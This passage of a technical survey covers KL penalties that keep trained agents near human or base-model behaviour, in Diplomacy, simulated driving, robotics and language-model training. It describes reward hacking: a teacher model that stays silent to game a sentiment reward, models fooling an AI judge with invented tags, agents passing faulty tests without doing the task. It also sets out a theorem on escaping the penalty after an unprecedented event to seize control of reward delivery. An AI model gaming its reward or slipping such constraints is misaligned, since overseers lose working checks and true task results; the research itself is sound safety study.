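A cloning loss requires the agent to match people only in the recorded situations. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a KL penalty applies in the situations the agent reaches. The penalty can therefore restrain the agent where no demonstrator has been, but there it relies on the clone's extrapolation from the recorded data.

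Most experiments with human anchors use a KL penalty with a fixed weight β, so they test agents that optimize a weighted sum rather than agents with a success floor.

### Playing Diplomacy with people

Many agents learn games by self-play, which means playing with copies of themselves. This produces superhuman play in chess, but in cooperative games it can produce conventions that no human partner shares, even though they work well among the copies.

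Diplomacy is such a game. Seven players move at the same time and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. It is very hard to win without help from other players. In the no-press version the players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method for this game called piKL. On each turn, every player's policy should maximise:

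expected score − β × KL(π‖τ)

If the other players' policies were fixed, the usual exponential rule for a KL penalty would give the best policy. Because the other players also adapt, piKL recomputes the policies many times and plays the average.

The clone alone predicted human moves well but played weakly. With β = 0.1, piKL predicted them equally well and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone did against six copies of the clone. With β = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than a search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6 percent better. In chess and Go, a search anchored to a clone won more than 85 percent of its games against the clone. It also predicted human moves slightly better. For chess players rated around 1900, it got 54.3 percent right, compared with 53.2 percent for the clone.

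These penalties still let the agent diverge a lot from the clone. It can always copy the clone without a penalty, so it diverges only if the extra score exceeds β times the divergence. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence on each turn is therefore at most 1/β, which is 10 nats for β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats for β = 0.001.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined this planning method with self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans as if each player's β were drawn at random from a range, so that some players stick closely to human habits and others care more about winning. Diplodocus itself plays with the lowest β in the range.

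Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who didn't know which player was the agent. The two versions averaged 27 and 26 percent of the score, against an equal share of 14 percent. They ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opponents. An agent trained by self-play without human data averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd of 43. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

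The margins of error were large, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. It also did not clearly beat an agent that was trained to play as well as possible against clones and averaged 23 percent.

Starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent human-like. One agent began training as a clone of human play but had no penalty for diverging from it, and its moves became less human-like as training continued.

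The tournament is good evidence that an anchor helps an agent cooperate with people, but weaker evidence that it makes an agent safe, because Diplodocus chose most of its own moves with a β of only 0.0001. The human data helped Diplodocus mainly by making its model of the other players more accurate.

### Driving among people

Traffic depends on conventions too. Cars trained by self-play have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) note in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They trained simulated cars with a reward for reaching a destination and a KL penalty towards a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving.

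They then placed single cars among recorded human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. The anchored cars collided in 14.7 percent of runs and reached their destination in 76 percent. Cars without the anchor collided in 27.3 percent and reached their destination in 67 percent. The clone collided about as often as the anchored cars but reached its destination in only 44 percent of runs. In the training scenes, the anchor kept cars about 60 percent closer to the routes people had driven and lowered their arrival rate by only one percentage point.

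The anchored cars didn't reproduce all the faults in the data. Replaying the recorded actions took a car off the road more than 12 percent of the time, while the anchored cars left the road in 2 to 4 percent of runs in the training scenes. An imperfect clone can therefore be a useful anchor if the task reward penalises its mistakes.

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a large traffic model as the anchor instead of a small clone. The large model sees the whole scene, while each car sees only its surroundings. Besides the KL penalty, a car receives a reward for each action equal to the log of the action's probability under the large model. The cars scored 0.741 on a standard test of realism, compared with 0.710 without an anchor and 0.766 for the large model itself. Their policy ran about ten times as fast as the large model. With the anchor, Chang and colleagues could remove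 the reward for reaching the destination without hurting the cars' performance, presumably because human drivers usually have a destination.

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human driving data an anchor needs. They trained cars on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, with anchors made from different amounts of it. The table shows how the cars performed in new scenes among recorded human traffic.

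| Human driving behind the anchor | Arrived safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Anchoring to a reference learned from thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. A leading model trained only to imitate 52 days of human driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 percent. The anchor also made at-fault collisions milder. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23 to 2 percent. But anchored cars left the road about twice as often as unanchored ones.

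The anchored cars also took longer to finish, averaging 64 steps (6.4 seconds) against 38 for the unanchored cars. The reward was worth less the later it came, which gave every car a reason to hurry. Cornelisse and colleagues observe that a human driver wants to arrive on time, not as early as possible. A goal-bounded agent has the same kind of aim, so it would have less haste for a human anchor to correct.

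All these results come from simulation, and recorded traffic doesn't react to the car being tested. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored cars' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues don't know how sensitive the method is to the clone's quality.

### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

A clone can be confidently wrong in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, using clones that control simulated robots. For each situation, a neural network sets the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the clone draws its action from that distribution. The variance should be small where people acted consistently and large where there is no data, but in the trained networks it was small near the demonstrations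 and fell almost to zero away from them.

This happens because behavioural cloning trains a network to fit the recorded actions and does not require high variance away from the recorded data.

A low variance makes the KL penalty very steep. If the mean actions of the agent and the clone differ by 0.2, the divergence is 2 nats when both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 200 nats when both have a standard deviation of 0.01. The penalty is therefore highest where the clone's predictions are least reliable, and it pushes the agent to copy them.

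Rudner and colleagues tested this with a simulated robotic hand that had to open a door, using 25 demonstrations. They gave several reference policies the same mean actions and changed only how the variance was computed. Following the mean actions alone opened the door about 80 percent of the time. With variances from neural networks, including methods designed to measure uncertainty, the agents succeeded at most 20 percent of the time. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data, they succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time.

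The neural-network references in the test already had a minimum variance, and it did not solve the problem. A minimum stops the penalty from exploding, but it gives the agent no signal of where the clone is less reliable. The Gaussian process was fast enough to be practical. In another task, it raised the time per training round from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 data points, and to 47 with 15,000.

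In the extreme case, the reference always takes one particular action, and refusing that action makes the divergence infinite. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* handles this by letting the student disagree completely in a fixed percentage of the situations it visits. This makes learning possible, but it would be risky for a safety default, because a single harmful action might fall within the exempt percentage.

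The Gaussian process also has a drawback as a safety measure. It weakens the penalty in unfamiliar situations, which helps if the agent needs to explore there and the task reward is right. But if the reward is flawed, the agent is most free to exploit the flaw where people have given the least guidance.

### Near the imitator but far from the person

Cohen and colleagues show that this problem remains even if the imitator's uncertainty is ideal. They begin with the fact that KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, so A can be far from C even when A is near B and B is near C.

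Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button. An imitator that has seen a limited number of demonstrations presses it with probability 0.01, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then:

KL(person‖imitator) = −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats

KL(agent‖imitator) = 0

KL(agent‖person) = infinite

The probability 0.01 could be any small positive number. The person and the agent can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the agent still does something the person would never do. With the probability at 0.01 and a budget of 0.1 nats from the imitator, the agent could press the button about 8 percent of the time.

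Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, but a divergence in that direction only lightly penalises the imitator for adding actions the person would not take. The agent's penalty is KL(agent‖imitator), so those actions count as part of the default.

### Why an unprecedented event opens a loophole

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a Bayesian imitator, which assigns weights to many candidate models of the person. It raises the weights of models that predicted the person's past actions well, and it predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of the models' predictions. In the theorem, the candidates are all the models a computer program can express, and a program of n bits starts with weight 2^−n, so simpler models start with more weight.

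Suppose an event E now happens for the first time. For each candidate model, there is another candidate, the switching model, that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the person will follow some very effective plan for achieving the agent's goal. Past observations can't distinguish the two models because their predictions have been identical so far.

The program for the switching model is Δ bits longer than the original. The extra bits have to describe E, the agent's goal and the level of performance to reach, and include a fixed amount of code for finding a plan that reaches that level. They don't have to describe the plan itself, because a program that searches through all plans can be short even if the plan is complicated and the search would take far too long to run.

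Each switching model therefore has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Since this holds for every candidate, the switching models together have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens. The imitator then gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the effective plan gives it. An agent that follows the plan has a policy ratio of at most 2^Δ, and so:

KL(agent‖imitator) ≤ Δ × ln 2

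This limit applies to everything the agent does after E. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the divergence would be at most 693 nats. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.001 nats per action.

The limit doesn't depend on what the demonstrators did. They might never behave as the plan requires, but the imitator can't rule out that they would after E, because its data includes no examples of what they do then.

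More demonstrations help very little. They leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but some always remain. For example, the agent's billionth step is unprecedented and takes few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can copy the imitator until such an event, with no divergence, and then switch to its own plan.

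Cohen and colleagues worry that an agent maximising a flawed reward could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of how people deliver it. If this requires only a few hundred nats of divergence from the reference policy, a penalty on divergence would not stop the agent unless its budget for its whole lifetime were even smaller.

A goal-bounded agent doesn't seek the highest reward, which removes part of this worry. But the theorem holds for any level of performance below the best achievable, including a success floor. After an unprecedented event, some policy always meets the floor with a divergence of at most Δ × ln 2, even if no person would have succeeded. A moderate divergence from the imitator is therefore no evidence that a person might have acted the same way, though the theorem doesn't imply that the KL-minimal policy will be harmful.

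### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat with a student. The base policy was Mixtral, an open-weight model trained to predict text, which also wrote the student's replies. A separate program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this rating as its reward. An episode ended when the conversation reached 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

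They first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty for each token. Either the teacher found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the teacher learned nothing. So they built a policy whose total KL over an episode could not exceed a set budget, and ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The teachers learned to send empty messages. The student tended to respond to these with empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the teachers' budget. After that, the conversation already contained a run of empty messages, so the base model predicted more of them, and continuing added very little divergence.

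With 20 nats, the teacher could establish this pattern reliably. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and therefore increased the reward. 10 nats were too few for the teacher to change the spacing, and it only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation silent.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
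|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Each figure is how often the judge chose the teacher named first. Both trained teachers were much worse than the base model, and the one with the larger budget was the worst.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the teachers should have behaved more normally if the average mattered. Once the teacher had used the divergence needed to start the pattern, a longer conversation only gave it more time to benefit.

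The experiment also suggests that the agent diverged more from real people than from the base model. A policy ratio of e^10 is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teacher diverged from the human data by more than 10 nats. They did not measure that divergence, and the conclusion depends on their guess about how rare such conversations are.

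The experiment confirms only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can steer a predictive model into a simple pattern and then follow that pattern with only a small divergence penalty. But silence is already simple, so the experiment does not test the claim that a plan is easy to describe because it is nearly optimal. The researchers also did not introduce an unprecedented event, and Mixtral only approximates a Bayesian imitator. The results come from six training runs on one task, after the researchers discarded a seventh in which the teacher had learned too little. The agent taught badly, which is far from a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues write that the systems of the time were too weak to show the theorised failure precisely.

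One possible fix is to penalise unusual behaviour at several levels, so that a conversation has to look normal both token by token and in summary. "The teacher never replies" might be an improbable summary even when each empty message is probable given the ones before it. But another model would have to estimate the summary's probability, and it could make the same kind of mistake as the imitator.

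### Asking for help when the models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate model gives it, rather than averaging the candidates. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose there are two equally plausible models of how an employee would handle the signed-form task:

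| | Wait | Send reminders | Forge | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

An averaging imitator would forge 5 percent of the time, and an agent could raise that rate. The pessimistic imitator never forges, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the employee forging. An agent that forged even occasionally would have infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

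To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is small enough, the true model of the person will very probably never be dropped.

The guarantee then follows in three steps. Write μ for the person's policy, ν for the pessimistic imitator and π for the agent. Because μ is one of the models kept, the lowest probability cannot be higher than μ's:

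ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a

Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so for every action the agent might take:

log(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ log(π(a)/μ(a))

Averaging both sides over the agent's actions gives:

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ)

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never do something, an agent with finite divergence will never do it either. In the button example, the imitator would have to give pressing the button zero probability, so the agent could not press it.

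The first drawback is that the agent needs people who can answer its questions. In the table, an agent that always acted without asking would diverge by at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, at this step, whichever action it chose. A hundred such steps would add at least 22 nats. If the plausible models had no action in common, acting without asking would always have infinite divergence, so the agent could only ask.

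Requests for help become rarer as the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite. This still allows many requests. For example, a probability that fell as t^−0.4, where t is the number of steps so far, would satisfy the condition, but the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps.

Choosing α is also difficult. For a 99 percent chance of always keeping the true model, α must be less than a hundredth of that model's starting weight. Even if the shortest program for the person's behaviour were only 100 bits long, α would have to be below about 10^−32. The imitator would then keep very many models, which disagree more often as their number grows.

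A goal-bounded agent also needs a rule for how asking for help affects its success floor. If a request for help counts as failure, a floor of 0.9 gives the agent a reason to act when it should ask. It seems better to count a task as successful if the person completes it, or to suspend the floor until the person has answered.

Even a perfect version of the method only keeps the agent's behavior close to the person's, so harms that people cause occasionally can still become much more common. The method protects most strongly against things the person would never do.

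Staying close to human behaviour also limits what an agent can achieve. People could recognise a cure for malaria without being able to find one, so a designer may be able to reward good results even when nobody could demonstrate the steps. An agent that takes only steps a person might take could miss such a cure, and it is unclear what it could usefully ask someone who didn't understand the step. But people may be no better at judging the results of unfamiliar plans than at saying what normal behaviour would be. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method would not give the best possible performance, but they hope it would allow moderately superhuman performance without catastrophe.

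The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues therefore could not test it, and no later test seems to have appeared. They suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might approximate the set of plausible candidates, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible. In the robotics work of Rudner and colleagues, ensembles did not fully prevent overconfidence away from the demonstrations, which supports this caution. If every model in an ensemble made the same confident mistake, the agent would not ask for help.

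## What has training language models shown about staying near a base model?

A KL penalty can slow a language model's exploitation of a flawed reward, but it cannot correct the flaw. If the base model passes a test mostly by exploiting its flaws, a nearby model that passes more often will mostly do the same. Staying near the base model also preserves skills, though ordinary reinforcement learning achieves much of this without a penalty. Some developers have dropped the penalty, and others update the reference model during training, which lets the trained model end up farther from where it began.

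### How the penalty came into use

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) traces the KL penalty to 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues, who called it conservative fine-tuning. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty in RLHF in 2019, and it became a standard part of the method.

The penalty addresses a problem that arises even when the reward is perfectly accurate. A model trained only to maximise reward ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring texts. Researchers have observed the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. With the penalty, the best policy is instead:

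probability of a text = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The base model is the prior belief, exp(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief.

In the signed-form task, a floor of 0.9 corresponds to evidence that favours success over failure by 81 to 1. This evidence does not distinguish reminders from forgery.

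Korbak and colleagues support this reading by pointing out that reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to collapse, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that closeness to the target distribution explains the success of RLHF better than reward maximisation does. They acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

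But the penalty does not always prevent collapse. In another example from Dymetman, sequences of three tokens pass a test if the first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35 percent of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token cannot directly depend on the first. With β at 0.5, it spreads probability over about 19 of the 27 possible sequences. With β at 0.1, it produces the same sequence 97 percent of the time, although the same network could have stayed much closer to the base model's mix of passing sequences.

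### Is the base model worth staying near?

Some alignment researchers regard staying close to web text as a stopgap. They argue that designers should specify what they want and optimise for it. On this view, if one action is best, an agent should take it, and randomness inherited from the base model has no value. If a user wants ten different drafts, the reward should favour drafts that differ from the earlier ones. A KL penalty is still useful in practice, because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

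Others reply that people may never be able to give good feedback on the hardest tasks, such as judging whether a complicated answer is true. If so, staying close to existing text protects against optimising for bad feedback. Staying close may even be the real aim if the model's job is to predict the world, since a predictor should change its distribution only as far as the evidence requires. Feedback is already imperfect on fairly simple tasks. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators in two well-known RLHF projects agreed with one another only 68 and 72 percent of the time.

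The disagreement is largely about how much a designer can specify. If the designer knows that forgery is possible, an explicit rule against it is better than a penalty that preserves the base model's rate of forgery. Staying near the base model is more useful against harms that nobody listed, but the web text it was trained on contains examples of those too.

### True reward rises and then falls

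In an early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimising for an imperfect reward moves a model away from its starting point. They needed a true reward that they could measure cheaply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

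As KL divergence from the initial model grew, the true reward first rose and then fell. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. There the true reward, counted from its starting level, followed the formula:

true reward = d × (a − c × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. The formula peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d replacing the second d in the formula. Reward models trained on more data gave better results.

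No single KL limit suited both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers amounts to about 5.9 nats, while reinforcement learning diverged much further as its results improved and then declined. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. This later happened with the chat teacher that learned to send empty messages.

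Adding an explicit KL penalty did not change the true reward reached at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

A success floor also makes an agent stop early. But if the floor is set on measured reward, the agent could reach it before or after true reward peaks, and no one could tell which from the measured reward alone.

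The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's comparisons of answers and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too.

### Staying near preserves earlier skills

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a new task: reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved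 much more of the models' earlier ability than supervised fine-tuning did.

To find out why, they built a small task in which a network had to tell odd digits from even ones and could succeed in many ways, because any digit of the right kind counted as correct. The network's KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

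They then used supervised training to teach the network the correct answers that required the least divergence from the base model. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that divergence from the base model matters more than the training method.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this distance small because the model learns from outputs it already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the policies a model can represent, training on a pass-or-fail reward leads to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among those that always succeed. Such training therefore behaves like a goal-bounded agent with a floor of 1 and KL divergence as its secondary cost. To predict forgetting, they used the reverse, KL(π₀‖π), but in the digit task KL(π‖π₀) predicted it almost as well, explaining 93 percent of the variation.

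Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, by the initial model, were not enough to achieve this.

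The skills Chen and colleagues tested included handling harmful requests, which fine-tuning often damages. This is some evidence that staying near the base model helps preserve safety training. But average benchmark scores are weak evidence about rare harmful actions, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody has established whether the link between KL and forgetting holds in the largest models.

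### Why some developers dropped the penalty

Developers often train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution, supplies the reward. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removed the KL penalty from this kind of training. It argues that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary.

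The resulting model scored 50 on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 for a similar DeepSeek model, and needed half as many training steps. The paper lists successive improvements from other changes, such as how to treat overlong answers, but does not measure how much removing the penalty contributed. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing the penalty.

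*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that a penalty on KL(π‖π₀) limits improvement because it keeps the model from exploring reasoning that the reference model would not produce. It proposes using KL(π₀‖π) instead. The limit that hinders a developer who wants new abilities is the reason a designer who wants a safe default would use the penalty.

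Practice in 2026 is mixed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a KL penalty as typical of RLHF, because a model that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) calls the penalty common in RLVR. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports that recent RLVR work, such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo, has generally removed it, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability.

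None of these recipes sets a minimum success rate. Dymetman suggests adding one to RLVR by running the base model on a sample of tasks, estimating how often it passes, and calculating the β that would produce the desired pass rate.

### The penalty matters most when a model can fool the test

Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen model on school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the answers exactly. In others, a small language model that was given the correct answer graded them from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models solved correctly.

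| Training | Exact check, 0.5 billion parameters | Exact check, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With an exact check, the KL penalty did not help, and it lowered the smaller model's score by eight percentage points. With the AI judge, the larger model became almost useless without a penalty and improved considerably with one. Models trained without a penalty had learned to add extra brackets and invented formatting tags that confused the judge. Only the smaller model's figures are averages over several runs, but the difference the penalty made to the larger model is too big to be a minor fluctuation.

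Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in every column. It penalises the gradient of the reward, which is how sharply the reward changes when the network's parameters change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often depend on narrow peaks in the measured reward, and that this penalty steers training away from those peaks. In a test of general chat ability, their largest model beat a reference answer 59.2 percent of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither.

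Gradient regularisation has no default policy, so it does not discourage behaviour merely for being unfamiliar. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it could favour a wrong answer if the judge scores a broad range of similar answers too highly. But their results show that a designer worried about errors in the reward has alternatives to keeping the model near a default policy, and that these may work better.

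### What happens when the reference moves

In long training runs, a fixed reference can stop a model from learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, attributes this to accumulated divergence, which can outweigh the reward after a few hundred steps. The ProRL method solves this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such resets as a remedy for a sudden drop in programming scores, and for runs where progress stalled as KL divergence spiked.

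Resetting the reference model can improve results. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time with regular resets and 62.2 percent with a fixed reference model. Three of the four models they tested improved with resets, and the fourth did about equally well either way.

They also show that the best policy after i rounds of training with resets is the best policy for the original reference with a penalty weight of β/i. Ten rounds therefore allow as much departure as a penalty one tenth as strong. In practice, resetting worked better than lowering the weight, which they attribute to how resets change the course of training.

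A moving reference also loosens a cap on the policy ratio. Suppose a designer caps the ratio at 2 in each round and uses each round's policy as the reference for the next. After ten rounds, the agent can be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the original policy to cause an event. An event with a base probability of 0.0001 could reach a probability of about 0.10, even though the agent obeyed the cap in every round.

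KL budgets loosen even faster. With 0.1 nats per round, the same event could reach a probability of 0.02 after one round and 0.49 after four. A single budget of 0.4 nats, measured from the original policy, would have kept it to about 0.07. Once an event has become fairly common, the next reference policy already gives it substantial probability, so making it more common adds little divergence.

Training without a KL penalty often includes a moving limit of this kind. *DAPO* gives the model no incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.28 times its value under the policy that produced the latest batch of answers. Because the limit moves with each batch, it slows the model's movement without limiting the total distance. Over ten batches, it would allow a token's probability to grow by a factor of about 12.

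A goal-bounded agent can stop changing its policy once it reaches its success floor. With a base success rate of 0.10, a floor of 0.9 and a cap of 2 per round, the agent could reach success rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 in four rounds. It could then copy its latest reference. But if each new task began with the reference left by the last one, the agent could keep drifting from the original model. A designer who wants the benefits of resets could keep a frozen copy of the original model and measure the cap from that.

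### When the success test is wrong

Suppose a base model completes a task and passes the test in 2 percent of runs, passes without completing the task in 8 percent, and fails the test in 90 percent. The designer sets a floor of 0.9 on the probability of passing. By the p/b rule, the KL-minimal agent multiplies the probability of every passing run by 9. It then completes the task in 18 percent of runs and passes without completing it in 72 percent.

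True success has risen ninefold, but four passes in five are still false. Even with a floor of 1, the agent would truly succeed only 20 percent of the time. Staying near the base model also makes the problem harder to correct, because cheating is closer than true success to what the base model does. An agent that fools the test 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails openly diverges from the base model by 1.96 nats, compared with 3.21 nats for one that truly succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails openly.

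*Catastrophic Goodhart* describes another way that staying near the base policy can fail, which requires rewards that can be extremely large. Suppose the measured reward is too high by 1,000 in one of every million runs of the base policy. An agent that produces this error once in 1,000 runs raises its average measured reward by about 1, with a divergence of only 0.006 nats. If the base policy instead produces an error of a million once in a trillion runs, an agent can get the same increase by producing it once in a million runs, with a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, an agent can raise its average measured reward by any amount while keeping its divergence from the base policy arbitrarily small.

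A yes-or-no measure of success prevents this, because no run can score above 1. Raising the pass rate from 0.10 to 0.90 requires at least 1.76 nats of divergence from the base model. The paper recommends bounded rewards as one way to avoid the problem.

But a bounded measure can still be wrong. The paper's guarantee that a KL penalty leads to good outcomes assumes light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. With a faulty test, the errors depend closely on true value, since a false pass is by definition a run without true success. The open reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light-tailed scores, so the paper suggests that a similar dependence explains why true reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

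Bounding the reward also discards information about how bad an outcome is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to consider huge losses because its designers limit the size of its rewards. A pass-or-fail test has the same drawback, because a ruinous way of passing gets the same score as a harmless one.

The p/b rule at least preserves the base model's ratio of true to false passes, whereas real training can lower it. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain that a network uses the same parameters for many outputs, so rewarding correct answers can also make false passes more likely. As false passes become more common, they have more influence on later training.

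In the simplest simulation, when 10% of passes were initially false, correctness improved throughout the recorded training. When 30% were false, it improved and then declined, and when 50% were false, it declined from the start.

They also trained a small language model to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The test checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. Before this training, they had taught the model with equal shares of correct answers and wrong answers that passed the test. After 20 rounds of training, the model passed the test 99.4 percent of the time but was correct only 2.2 percent of the time.

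The training record alone cannot reveal such a failure. Moya and colleagues prove that if training uses only the test's verdicts, the record looks the same whether the passes are true or false. A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, so it adds no information about correctness and cannot guarantee fewer false passes without also risking fewer correct answers.

Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for correctness. They then adjust each training step so that the false passes they find become less likely, while the pass rate remains free to rise. The model reached 97.2 percent correctness when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them. Each answer in this task was clearly right or wrong, and Moya and colleagues note that inaccurate audits would weaken the method.

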